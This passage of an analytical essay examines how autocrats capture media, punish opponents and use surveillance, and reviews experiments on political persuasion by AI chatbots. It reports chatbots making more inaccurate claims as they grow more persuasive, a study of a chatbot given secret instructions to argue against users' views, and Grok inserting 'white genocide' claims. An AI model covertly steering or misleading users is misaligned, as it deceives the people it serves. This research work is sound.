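News coverage changed along with state advertising. Szeidl and Szucs counted articles that mentioned a list of corruption scandals. Before Simicska's break with Orbán, *Magyar Nemzet* covered these scandals even less than a smaller right-wing paper that Simicska did not own. Afterwards it gave them about 70% more space than that paper did. The news site Origo changed in the opposite direction. In 2016 it was bought by a business group with links to a cousin of the central bank's governor, an Orbán ally. Origo's share of state-owned firms' advertising then rose by at least 49 percentage points relative to private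 firms, compared with the period before a government-friendly change of editor in 2014. The share of its articles that covered corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main competitor.

It is harder to show that the money caused the change in coverage. Simicska lost the advertising at the time he publicly insulted Orbán, so his paper may have turned against the government out of anger. Origo's new owners may have supported the government without payment. In the published version of the study, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) used a model to separate the effect of owners' views from that of exchanged favours, and found that both mattered. They also found that targeted advertising makes owning media more profitable for government supporters, so it can influence who the owners are. These results depend on the model's assumptions.

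Private firms may also be an imperfect basis for comparison. Atlatszo's *This is how politics distorts the advertising market in Hungary* describes research on how threats, blackmail and corruption diverted private advertising too. If private firms also faced pressure to favour government-friendly outlets, the comparison understates the favours. The study also measures what newspapers printed, not whether it changed votes.

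### Hundreds of outlets in one foundation

After the break with Simicska, several businessmen with separate links to Orbán's circle took over or founded right-wing outlets. Szeidl and Szucs found no direct business ties between the owners they examined and compared the arrangement to divide and rule. Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter and mayor of Orbán's home village, was one of the businessmen who rose under Orbán. According to Atlatszo's *Propaganda machine*, he became the richest man in Hungary and owned Mediaworks, the country's largest media publisher.

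Orbán's allies donated Mediaworks and other companies to the Central European Press and Media Foundation, or KESMA, in 2018. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* counts more than 470 outlets in the group. The government avoided a competition review by declaring KESMA to be of "strategic national importance", according to CEETV.

A foundation of this kind can remove the bargaining power that television owners had in Peru, where Montesinos needed every channel and each owner could therefore demand a high price. A Hungarian businessman who had given his newspapers away could no longer threaten to turn them against the government, as Simicska had done. No document shows that this was the reason for the donations, but it would explain why pooling the outlets suited Orbán better than leaving them with separate owners.

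State money kept much of this network going. *Az Origo fél év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított állami* (Német, 2026) examined contracts and media plans for 15 government campaigns between April and December 2025. The government spent at least 9 billion forints (about €23 million) on print and online advertising and another 7.1 billion on television. Among the outlets examined, Origo received the most, about half a billion forints in six months. Research cited in ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán's defeat* (2026) found that up to 90% of state advertising revenue went to pro-Fidesz outlets.

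After Orbán's defeat in April 2026, the new government ended the contract that had supplied most of Mediaworks's revenue, and in July the company announced about 200 job cuts, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large layoffs. Gábor Polyák, a media researcher who has since become head of Hungary's media authority, estimated in Columbia Journalism Review's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* that only about half a dozen right-wing news outlets could break even in a competitive market. If he is right, most of the network existed because the state paid for it. But the money did not keep Orbán in power, even though his allies controlled about 80% of the media market by one analysis.

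### What it cost to sign against Chávez

Bribes and advertising bought the cooperation of a few hundred or a few thousand people. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government could put pressure on millions, because it was a large employer and knew who had signed petitions to remove him. Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million people signed at least one of three petitions. A billboard in Caracas carried the warning "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." After Chávez won the recall vote of August 2004, software called Maisanta spread through government offices. Officials could enter the identity number of any of 12.4 million registered voters and see whether that person had signed the third petition.

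In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009) matched the same database to Venezuela's national household survey by neighbourhood, date of birth and sex, which gave them a sample of about 146,000 people. They compared signers with non-signers in each year from 1997 to 2006. The gap between the two groups in wages and employment was stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006 signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to those of non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the published version (Hsieh and colleagues, 2011), the fall in employment is 1.3 points.

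The pattern of losses suggests that the software was responsible. People who had signed the third petition lost about 8 or 9% of their earnings, while those who had signed only the earlier petitions, which the software did not include, had no measurable loss. Signers also became less likely to work for the state, by an amount equal to roughly a tenth of public employment, and more likely to work informally, without a proper contract. Wages did not fall for non-signers in the kinds of jobs that signers usually held, so a slump in those occupations or industries does not explain the losses.

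Some of the estimates are weaker evidence that the software enabled retaliation. Signers had already begun to move into informal work in 2003 and 2004, mostly before the software circulated. Employers may have started to retaliate early, since a pro-government legislator had posted the names online, or the signers may have moved for some other reason. So many households dropped out of the survey that Hsieh and colleagues had to compare different samples of people each year instead of following the same ones. If well-paid signers emigrated after 2004, average pay among those who stayed would have fallen even if nobody had punished them.

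Hsieh and colleagues also asked 1,248 Venezuelans about their jobs in 2008. About 13% had changed jobs since 2002, and a tenth of those blamed politics at least in part. That is only about 17 people, so the survey adds little to the main result, though some of those surveyed may have been afraid to answer.

The study measures the punishment, not its effect on later behaviour. The average loss was only 5% because it combines many people who lost nothing with some who lost their jobs, and nobody could be sure in advance which group they would be in. With the database, a manager in any public office could check an applicant in seconds, so the government did not need secret police to investigate each one.

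### Middle classes that work for the state

A government that employs many people may not need to dismiss anyone to discourage dissent, because employees can see the risk for themselves. This matters for the old theory that a growing middle class will demand political rights. The political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld tested the theory in *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017), using the protests against electoral fraud that began in Russia in December 2011. Rosenfeld combined surveys of protesters with data on the wider population, much as epidemiologists compare patients with healthy people to find the causes of a disease.

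Professionals employed by the state were significantly less likely to protest than those in private firms, even when they held similar political views. Rosenfeld estimated that about 90,000 more people would have joined the protests if state professionals had protested at the same rate. A later book, *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020), extends the argument to other post-Soviet countries. Teachers, doctors and managers there have a stake in the regime that employs them, even though they may be educated and fairly well paid.

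The main difficulty is that people choose their jobs. Cautious people may both prefer secure state employment and avoid demonstrations, in which case the job itself would explain less of their absence from protests than it seems to. Surveys can adjust for the political views people report but cannot easily measure caution. The Venezuelan study is stronger on this point because it compares the same broad groups before and after the list appeared. Rosenfeld's work adds evidence about behaviour that the Venezuelan study lacks.

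In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview that Fortune published in July, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) argues that the economic reforms Western governments and lenders promoted from the 1980s often made repression worse. His book, *The Road to Repression*, describes how human rights abuses rose after liberalisation in Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal. Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek had influenced the reforms by arguing that selling state firms and opening markets would free people from the dependence on the state that keeps them quiet.

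Kaire's explanation is that liberalisation creates new business owners who may later demand a share of power, so the ruler's own supporters, such as party officials and army officers, feel threatened. If they are strong enough to remove the ruler, he has to reassure them, and one way is to crack down on the opposition. In Kaire's account, Mexico's presidents turned on opponents they had long tolerated in order to compensate the party elite for reforms it disliked. A ruler with weak elites has no need to do this, so the theory predicts that the same reform will have different effects depending on how strong the elites are.

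In the interview, Kaire gives loose figures, saying both that about half of all autocracies became more abusive after opening their economies and that "most" dictatorships that liberalised followed this pattern. Neither figure is enough to show that the reforms were the cause, because governments often liberalise during economic crises, which can themselves lead to protests and repression. Kaire's broader claim that dictatorships are as repressive as ever also conflicts with Guriev and Treisman's finding that political killings and mass imprisonment have declined, unless other kinds of repression increased enough to offset the decline.

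Kaire's account of Mexico is compatible with Greene's, in which the PRI lost power after it sold the state firms that had paid for its campaigns. A ruling party that loses its resources can turn to repression and still lose power eventually. Liberalisation may therefore weaken autocrats in the long run while putting their opponents in more danger in the meantime.

### Whether private wealth leads to autocracy

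Moving wealth from the state to private owners might also create a new danger if a few of them become rich enough to buy the government. The economist Luigi Zingales argues in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that the more market power firms have, the more able they are to gain political power and the more they need it to protect their position. They spend money to gain influence and use the influence to make more money, which he calls a "Medici vicious circle" after the banking family that came to rule Florence. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) argues that the very rich can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) uses Israel to illustrate how billionaire patrons can capture media within a democracy, and argues that a version led by technology companies is forming in the United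 States.

Supporters of stronger antitrust law often point to Germany between the world wars. Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) argues that Germany's concentrated industry helped Hitler. The best measurement of business links to the Nazis is Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Betting on Hitler* (2008). They found that one in seven of the listed firms they studied, including many of the largest, had substantial ties to the Nazi party. Between January and March 1933, the shares of these firms did 5 to 8% better than those of other firms.

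Investors evidently expected firms with ties to the party to profit. But these firms' share prices rose after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January, so the rise reflects what his power was worth to them and does not show that they had put him in office. The historian Henry Ashby Turner argued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that large firms had mostly supported Hitler's conservative rivals until he took office. In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), the antitrust scholar Daniel Crane finds little evidence that monopolists brought Hitler to power but thinks that concentrated industry made it easier for him to consolidate power. That is plausible, because a government can more easily direct an industry that has only a few firms.

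The Nazis also soon asserted their power over business owners. In 1933 they forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his patents and then his company. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, who had financed them before they took power, broke with them in 1939, fled abroad and lost his property. In Peru, Russia and Hungary, too, owners needed the ruler more than he needed any one of them. Peru's government took Ivcher's channel, Russia's broke up Yukos, and Simicska lost his state advertising in Hungary, where Orbán's rule also helped make Mészáros rich.

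These examples are not a fair sample, because a tycoon who quietly buys a politician and never quarrels with him is much harder to notice than one who goes to prison. Boris Berezovsky helped bring Putin to power before Putin drove him out, and German industrialists gave Hitler money for the election of March 1933, when his position was still insecure. Private wealth seems to matter most while a leader is still competing for power, because once he controls the prosecutors and judges, he can usually take the wealth away.

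Kaire sees something similar in China, where the government has promoted AI firms that follow Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. New business owners who owe their success to Xi could give him an alternative to the established party elite. They would join his winning coalition without gaining much power over him. Kaire presents this as a possibility and does not claim to know how far it has gone.

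Concentrated wealth also does not always lead to autocracy. A few family-run conglomerates have dominated South Korea's economy since before the country became a democracy in 1987, and they have repeatedly been at the centre of political corruption. But neither the president nor Samsung, the country's most powerful company, controlled the judges. In 2017 the Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye from office, and other courts jailed both Park and Samsung's heir, Lee Jae-yong, for bribery.

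## Evidence on propaganda and AI persuasion

Montesinos paid more to Peru's television channels than to its judges and politicians combined, but we can't tell from his receipts whether television changed anyone's vote. To find out, researchers have to compare people who received a message with similar people who did not. Economists have done this for a Russian television channel, and several teams have done it for AI chatbots.

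### The effect of NTV on Russian votes

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studies Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. The other main channels promoted Unity, a party the Kremlin had created that autumn to support Putin.

About three quarters of Russians could receive NTV. Its signal came largely from transmitters that the Soviet state had built for an educational channel, so whether a town could watch it depended partly on old decisions unrelated to the election. Cities were still more likely than villages to get the signal, and city residents vote differently. Enikolopov and colleagues therefore compared areas that were alike in the characteristics they could measure, and assumed that chance decided which of them had NTV.

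Where people could watch NTV, the vote for Unity, the government party, was 8.9 percentage points lower and the combined vote for the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher. Turnout was 3.8 points lower, perhaps because some potential Unity voters stayed at home. Unity won about 23% of the national vote. If the estimate is right, Unity would have gained almost 9 points without NTV in the areas the channel reached, which had three quarters of the population, raising its national vote to about 30%.

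That is a large effect for one channel, and it helps explain why Putin hurried to control NTV. But the party voters were judging was about three months old, so they had few settled opinions for television to change. NTV was also partisan, so the estimate shows how much support a government can lose to a rival's propaganda. Neutral news might have had a smaller effect.

### Chatbots in controlled experiments

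A ruler needs cooperative owners and journalists to get a similar effect from television, but not from a chatbot, which can also argue with millions of people at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well chatbots persuade people. In the study, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

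The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive of the well-known commercial models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points. Conversation with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training a model specifically to persuade could do more. In one method, the model wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's opinion. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A government would therefore not need a leading AI company's help to build a persuasive chatbot.

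Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point, even when the model knew the person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. This weakens the fear that a state could use its files on citizens to write irresistible propaganda for each of them, although a secret police file contains more than these models had. In two American studies, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, but unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, it found no clear benefit from conversation either. Hackenburg and colleagues' British sample is much larger, so it is better able to detect a gap of three or four points.

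Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and co-authors had 2,306 people exchange messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). In the team's experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

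The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans already had firm opinions of Trump. In Canada and Poland, by contrast, one of the two candidates had never held elected office. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports a double-digit shift in opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people can have had fixed views. This fits the evidence from Russia, where television had a large effect on the vote for a new party.

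Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts the vote by less than one percentage point. The chatbot effects were measured on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate, so their much larger numbers can't be compared directly with shares of the vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 20 will still vote for the other one.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values worked less well than facts. Lin and co-authors found that a chatbot became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

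Many of these factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate overall, but the share fell as models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In the American, Canadian and Polish experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones.

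Falsehood does not seem to make a model's claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made and whether the other person felt lied to. This matters for Guriev and Treisman's model of informational autocracy, in which people give good news less weight once they learn that convincing lies have become easy to produce. The study's participants gave false claims about as much weight as true ones. But each participant met the persuader only briefly, and people who live under the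 same government for years have more chances to learn that it lies.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study compared newer AI models with ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, across 18,978 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Debaters who then trained against the AI improved slightly but were still less persuasive than it.

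The AI beat trained debaters because it could write so much. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared.

AI also got people to act. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. *AI out-persuades expert humans* also describes earlier research, including *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions. Conversations full of information, which are best at changing opinions, were less effective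 at getting people to sign. A ruler may therefore need one kind of message to win people's approval and another to get them to attend a rally or stay away from it.

The effects faded in every study that followed people up.

| Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots supporting Harris or Trump | 1 month | About a third |
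| AI in the 2026 study | 5–10 months | 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) |
| Humans in the 2026 study | 5–10 months | 5% (7.3 points fell to 0.4) |

A campaign can get around this by persuading people in the last weeks before a vote. A government that wants lasting approval would have to keep repeating the conversation, and people would have to agree to it each time.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

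Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of them at random. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

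The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. Velez and colleagues also calculated that, in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of the votes in the intended direction and the covert campaign 1%. The 1% is too small to distinguish from no effect.

The main obstacle was that people seldom talked about anything related to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. When they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, it did change people's opinions under similar instructions, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

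But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Even if the covert chatbot's whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect among them would be only about a sixth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert chatbot raised the subject only in passing, which must have made it less persuasive. The comparison also favors the open conversation because people gave their opinions immediately afterwards, before the effect could fade.

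A government could use a chatbot to persuade people more openly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues expect such open persuasion to drive users away. This protects users only if they can switch to another chatbot, which they could not do in a country where the state allows only one.

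### How state media influence language models

A government can also influence chatbots it does not own. Language models learn from text on the web, and where the government controls the press, it has shaped much of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

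That pattern alone does not prove that state media are the cause, because people who write in those languages may simply think better of their governments. Waight and colleagues therefore looked more closely at China and found articles scripted by the Chinese state in the data used to train language models. When they trained an open model further on such articles, it gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also answered the same questions more positively in Chinese than in English. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models have memorised more phrases from Chinese state media than older ones.

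State media's influence is probably greatest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and uses it to measure the share of web text that comes from such outlets. The share reaches 17.8% for Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people whom China's government has detained in large numbers. State media can also affect chatbots that search the web before they answer. When these chatbots drew on state media aimed at foreigners, their answers to the same question varied more between languages.

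Developers can try to filter this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), about a language model for European languages, explains why its developers filter Russian text with special care. Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, so most of what remains online gives the state's view. The Russian state also spreads propaganda abroad, and in 2024 a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. Filtering cannot, however, restore what censors prevented people from writing.

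It is less clear how much these slanted answers change what users think. The covert campaign about basic income failed largely because its subject rarely came up. Someone who asks a chatbot about China's leaders has already raised the subject and wants an answer, so slanted answers could have a larger effect. But a favourable tone is much weaker than a deliberate attempt to persuade.

### AI video in Hungary's 2026 campaign

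Fidesz lost Hungary's 2026 election, in which it used AI-generated content to a degree that no other EU country had experienced, according to Krekó, Demény and colleagues in *Hungary’s 2026 Election*.

Fidesz had previously relied on paid advertising. According to *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, the party and its allies accounted for 87% of spending on political advertisements on Google and Meta in Hungary in the first nine months of 2025. Both companies stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU that autumn. Political Capital found that AI-generated videos got past the companies' filters more easily than other political content, so Fidesz's allies could use them to keep advertising.

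Many of the videos were meant to frighten people. Some showed the horrors of war, and others portrayed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president and the head of the European Commission. The National Resistance Movement, a group allied with Fidesz, ran 15 versions of a video of an invented phone call between Magyar and the Commission's president. The video reached hundreds of thousands of people before Meta removed it. Pro-government media also circulated a fake, AI-written opposition programme that promised a tax on pets.

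In late March 2026, Political Capital interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone. It found that 73% had come across AI-generated content on social media, and 37% had at some point believed that manipulated content was real. The true share is probably higher than 37%, since people who never discovered they had been fooled could not report it. Among people who had seen deepfake videos, which imitate real people or events, 52% had been unsure whether a video was genuine, and 90% called the use of such content in politics entirely unacceptable.

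Krekó and colleagues give several reasons why the campaign failed to win over enough voters. The public rejected the use of AI fakes, and many people were tired of government disinformation. Magyar, whom voters trusted more than Orbán, publicly contradicted the government's claims and talked about healthcare, education and corruption. Warnings about expected manipulation reached people before the fakes did, and independent news sites had built up a large audience.

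These explanations are plausible, but the survey cannot test them. It did not measure whether the videos changed anyone's vote, and people who disapprove of a video may still be frightened by it. Political Capital itself takes Fidesz's 36% of the vote as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact, but nobody knows how Fidesz would have done without the videos. They may have won it votes, put voters off or made no difference. Fidesz also turned to them after its other campaign themes had failed to catch on, so its heavy use of AI may have resulted from its weakness. This was also a single election with an unusually strong challenger, so it is weak evidence of how the same videos would work elsewhere.

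### Why the experiments and the campaign disagree

In the Hungarian campaign, Fidesz used short, emotional AI videos that could not reply to the viewer, while the chatbots that did so well in the experiments held long conversations full of factual claims. The campaign therefore did not test such chatbots. Fidesz might have done better with them, but it would first have had to get people to talk to them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would choose to hold such demanding political conversations in ordinary life.

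Participants in most of these experiments also heard only one side. Hungarians, by contrast, could hear Magyar's reply to a false claim within hours, and they could read independent news online even though Orbán's allies controlled most of the media. If both sides in an election have equally persuasive AI, much of the effect should cancel out.

Trust in the source also matters, though the evidence is mixed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an "AI penalty", meaning that people held a campaign's use of AI against it. British and American participants imagined hearing from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, on behalf of a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. But earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. People may therefore dislike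 a campaign for using AI and still accept what it tells them. Hungarians had another reason for distrust, because Orbán's government had warned them of foreign enemies for years.

An autocrat can change some of these conditions by blocking foreign chatbots, promoting one that follows his instructions and closing the outlets that would contradict it. The public would then hear mainly one side, as participants in the experiments did. The NTV study suggests this would have a large effect, since a single independent channel reduced the government party's vote share by almost 9 percentage points. AI makes such control more useful, but closing a channel or blocking a website still takes obedient officials and judges.

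AI can already replace many of the people who write propaganda, run fake accounts or canvass voters. These people were always easier for a ruler to replace than Peru's television owners. In Hungary, Google and Meta were as hard to replace as those owners. Fidesz could make as many videos as it liked, but after the two companies stopped taking its advertisements, it had to rely on gaps in their filters to reach the same audience.

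## Evidence on surveillance

If propaganda fails, a ruler can try to find opponents before they organise. Secret police used to rely on informers, who needed paying and sometimes lied. Cameras, facial recognition and linked databases can now do much of this work. The best measurements of what a government gains from these systems come from China, a closed autocracy. Chinese local governments installed them at different times and on different scales, so researchers could compare the local governments.

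### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition because of unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and how the purchases affect the firms that supply it. The study uses a database that scans news articles to identify 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It also identifies 28,023 contracts, from nearly 3 million government contracts, in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

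When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies, security agencies' purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, so officials seem to have been reacting to the unrest. A local economic slump could cause both protests and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunderstorms, for example, affect whether people gather in the street but have no obvious connection with police purchasing. Purchases rose after this unrest too.

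Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for enforcement, although it still needs people to make arrests.

It is harder to tell whether the technology prevents protest. Police buy most of it where unrest is common, so a simple comparison would make facial recognition appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition with those that had bought little, during periods when the weather favoured protest. Each extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had bought high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect,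 and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no reduction to about half. It is statistically significant at the 5% level only in some versions of the test. Police purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, are also not random. An energetic police chief might buy the software and also infiltrate protest groups, in which case the estimate would combine the effects of both. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest, police hiring or officials' hopes of promotion could explain the pattern, and found no sign that they did. Their data end in 2020, two years before protests against Covid restrictions spread across China despite this equipment. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI makes local protest less likely, but it cannot show that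 AI would stop a national movement.

The suppliers also gained. After a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, probably because the contracts brought money and access to government data, which firms could use to develop other products. These firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase in an industry where few firms export. China's spending on political control may therefore improve the products that other governments can buy. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

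### From welfare to arrests

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) starts from the problem that a ruler cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people, because both hide their views. The ruler therefore spends money on services for everyone. This does not win over the determined opponents, but it satisfies the moderates, and protests stay small without them. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them costs less than pleasing everybody, so Xu's theory predicts more arrests and less spending on services.

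Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in phases. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. In the following two years, counties in the early group increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by about 12% more than the others. The difference was 4% under a method that allows for each county's earlier spending.

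The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Using lists compiled by human rights organisations, Xu counted 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The cameras led to about 0.1 more detentions a year in each pilot county, a large increase given an average of 0.13. The gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have arrested most dissidents by then, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

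Counties that finished the first phase early spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than would otherwise be expected, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfalls were larger than the extra security spending, so moving money between budgets does not fully explain them.

The evidence on arrests is better than the evidence on welfare. The number of hospital beds in the pilot counties fell by 2.4% relative to other counties, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not change measurably. Cotton output fell by 12%, which Xu treats as a sign of lower spending on agriculture. Street cameras seem an unlikely cause, and the pilot counties may have been urbanising faster. The early group in the first phase consisted of prefectures whose police had won awards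 for their work on the project, so their budgets might have grown anyway. Xu still found an increase of about 7% after matching them with counties where security spending had followed the same trend.

Both studies have limits as guides to electoral autocracies. They compare places within one country, so they cannot show whether surveillance makes the national government more secure. A Chinese county leader can also let welfare lag without losing votes, whereas a ruler who has to win elections is more likely to add surveillance to handouts than to replace handouts with surveillance. Xu expects the theory to hold in electoral autocracies too and cites Venezuela's punishment of petition signers, but Hugo Chávez greatly expanded social programmes in the same years.

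The information from surveillance is in some ways less useful where opposition is legal, because the government already knows who leads the opposition parties and cameras cannot record how anyone votes. Cameras are more useful for identifying the ordinary people who attend a rally or a funeral.

### Six systems compared

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from countries with very different governments. They followed each through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. Their sources included leaked screenshots, purchasing notices, audits and press investigations.

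| System | Where used | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading car number plates | Police must log a reason for each search but often enter vague ones |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city dropped it |
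| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel | Identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing, mainly of Uyghurs | It combines medical, utility, location and phone data |
| Sfera | Moscow | Facial recognition in the metro | Privacy limits do not apply to police and security agencies |

Police repeatedly searched administrative data that people had given to clinics, passport offices or electricity companies for ordinary reasons. In Xinjiang this made mass detention possible without advanced prediction. The cameras used sophisticated image recognition, but people were selected for detention by simple rules, and the grounds for suspicion included unauthorised preaching and donations to mosques.

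Sania and colleagues also describe symbolic safeguards, which are checks that exist on paper but hardly constrain anyone. The Israeli military said that analysts verified whether each of Lavender's targets met the criteria of international law, but investigative reporters found that analysts often checked only whether the target was male. American police have to give a reason when they search Flock's data, but an auditor can learn little from a vague reason.

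Sania and colleagues found these features in both democracies and autocracies and concluded that regime type is a poor guide to the risk. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They chose surveillance, policing and control systems with enough public information in English and looked for features that could help authoritarian rule, leaving features that might prevent it for later work. This method was likely to find something worrying in every country. Six cases also cannot show how common a problem is, and the study does not measure how much harm each feature caused.

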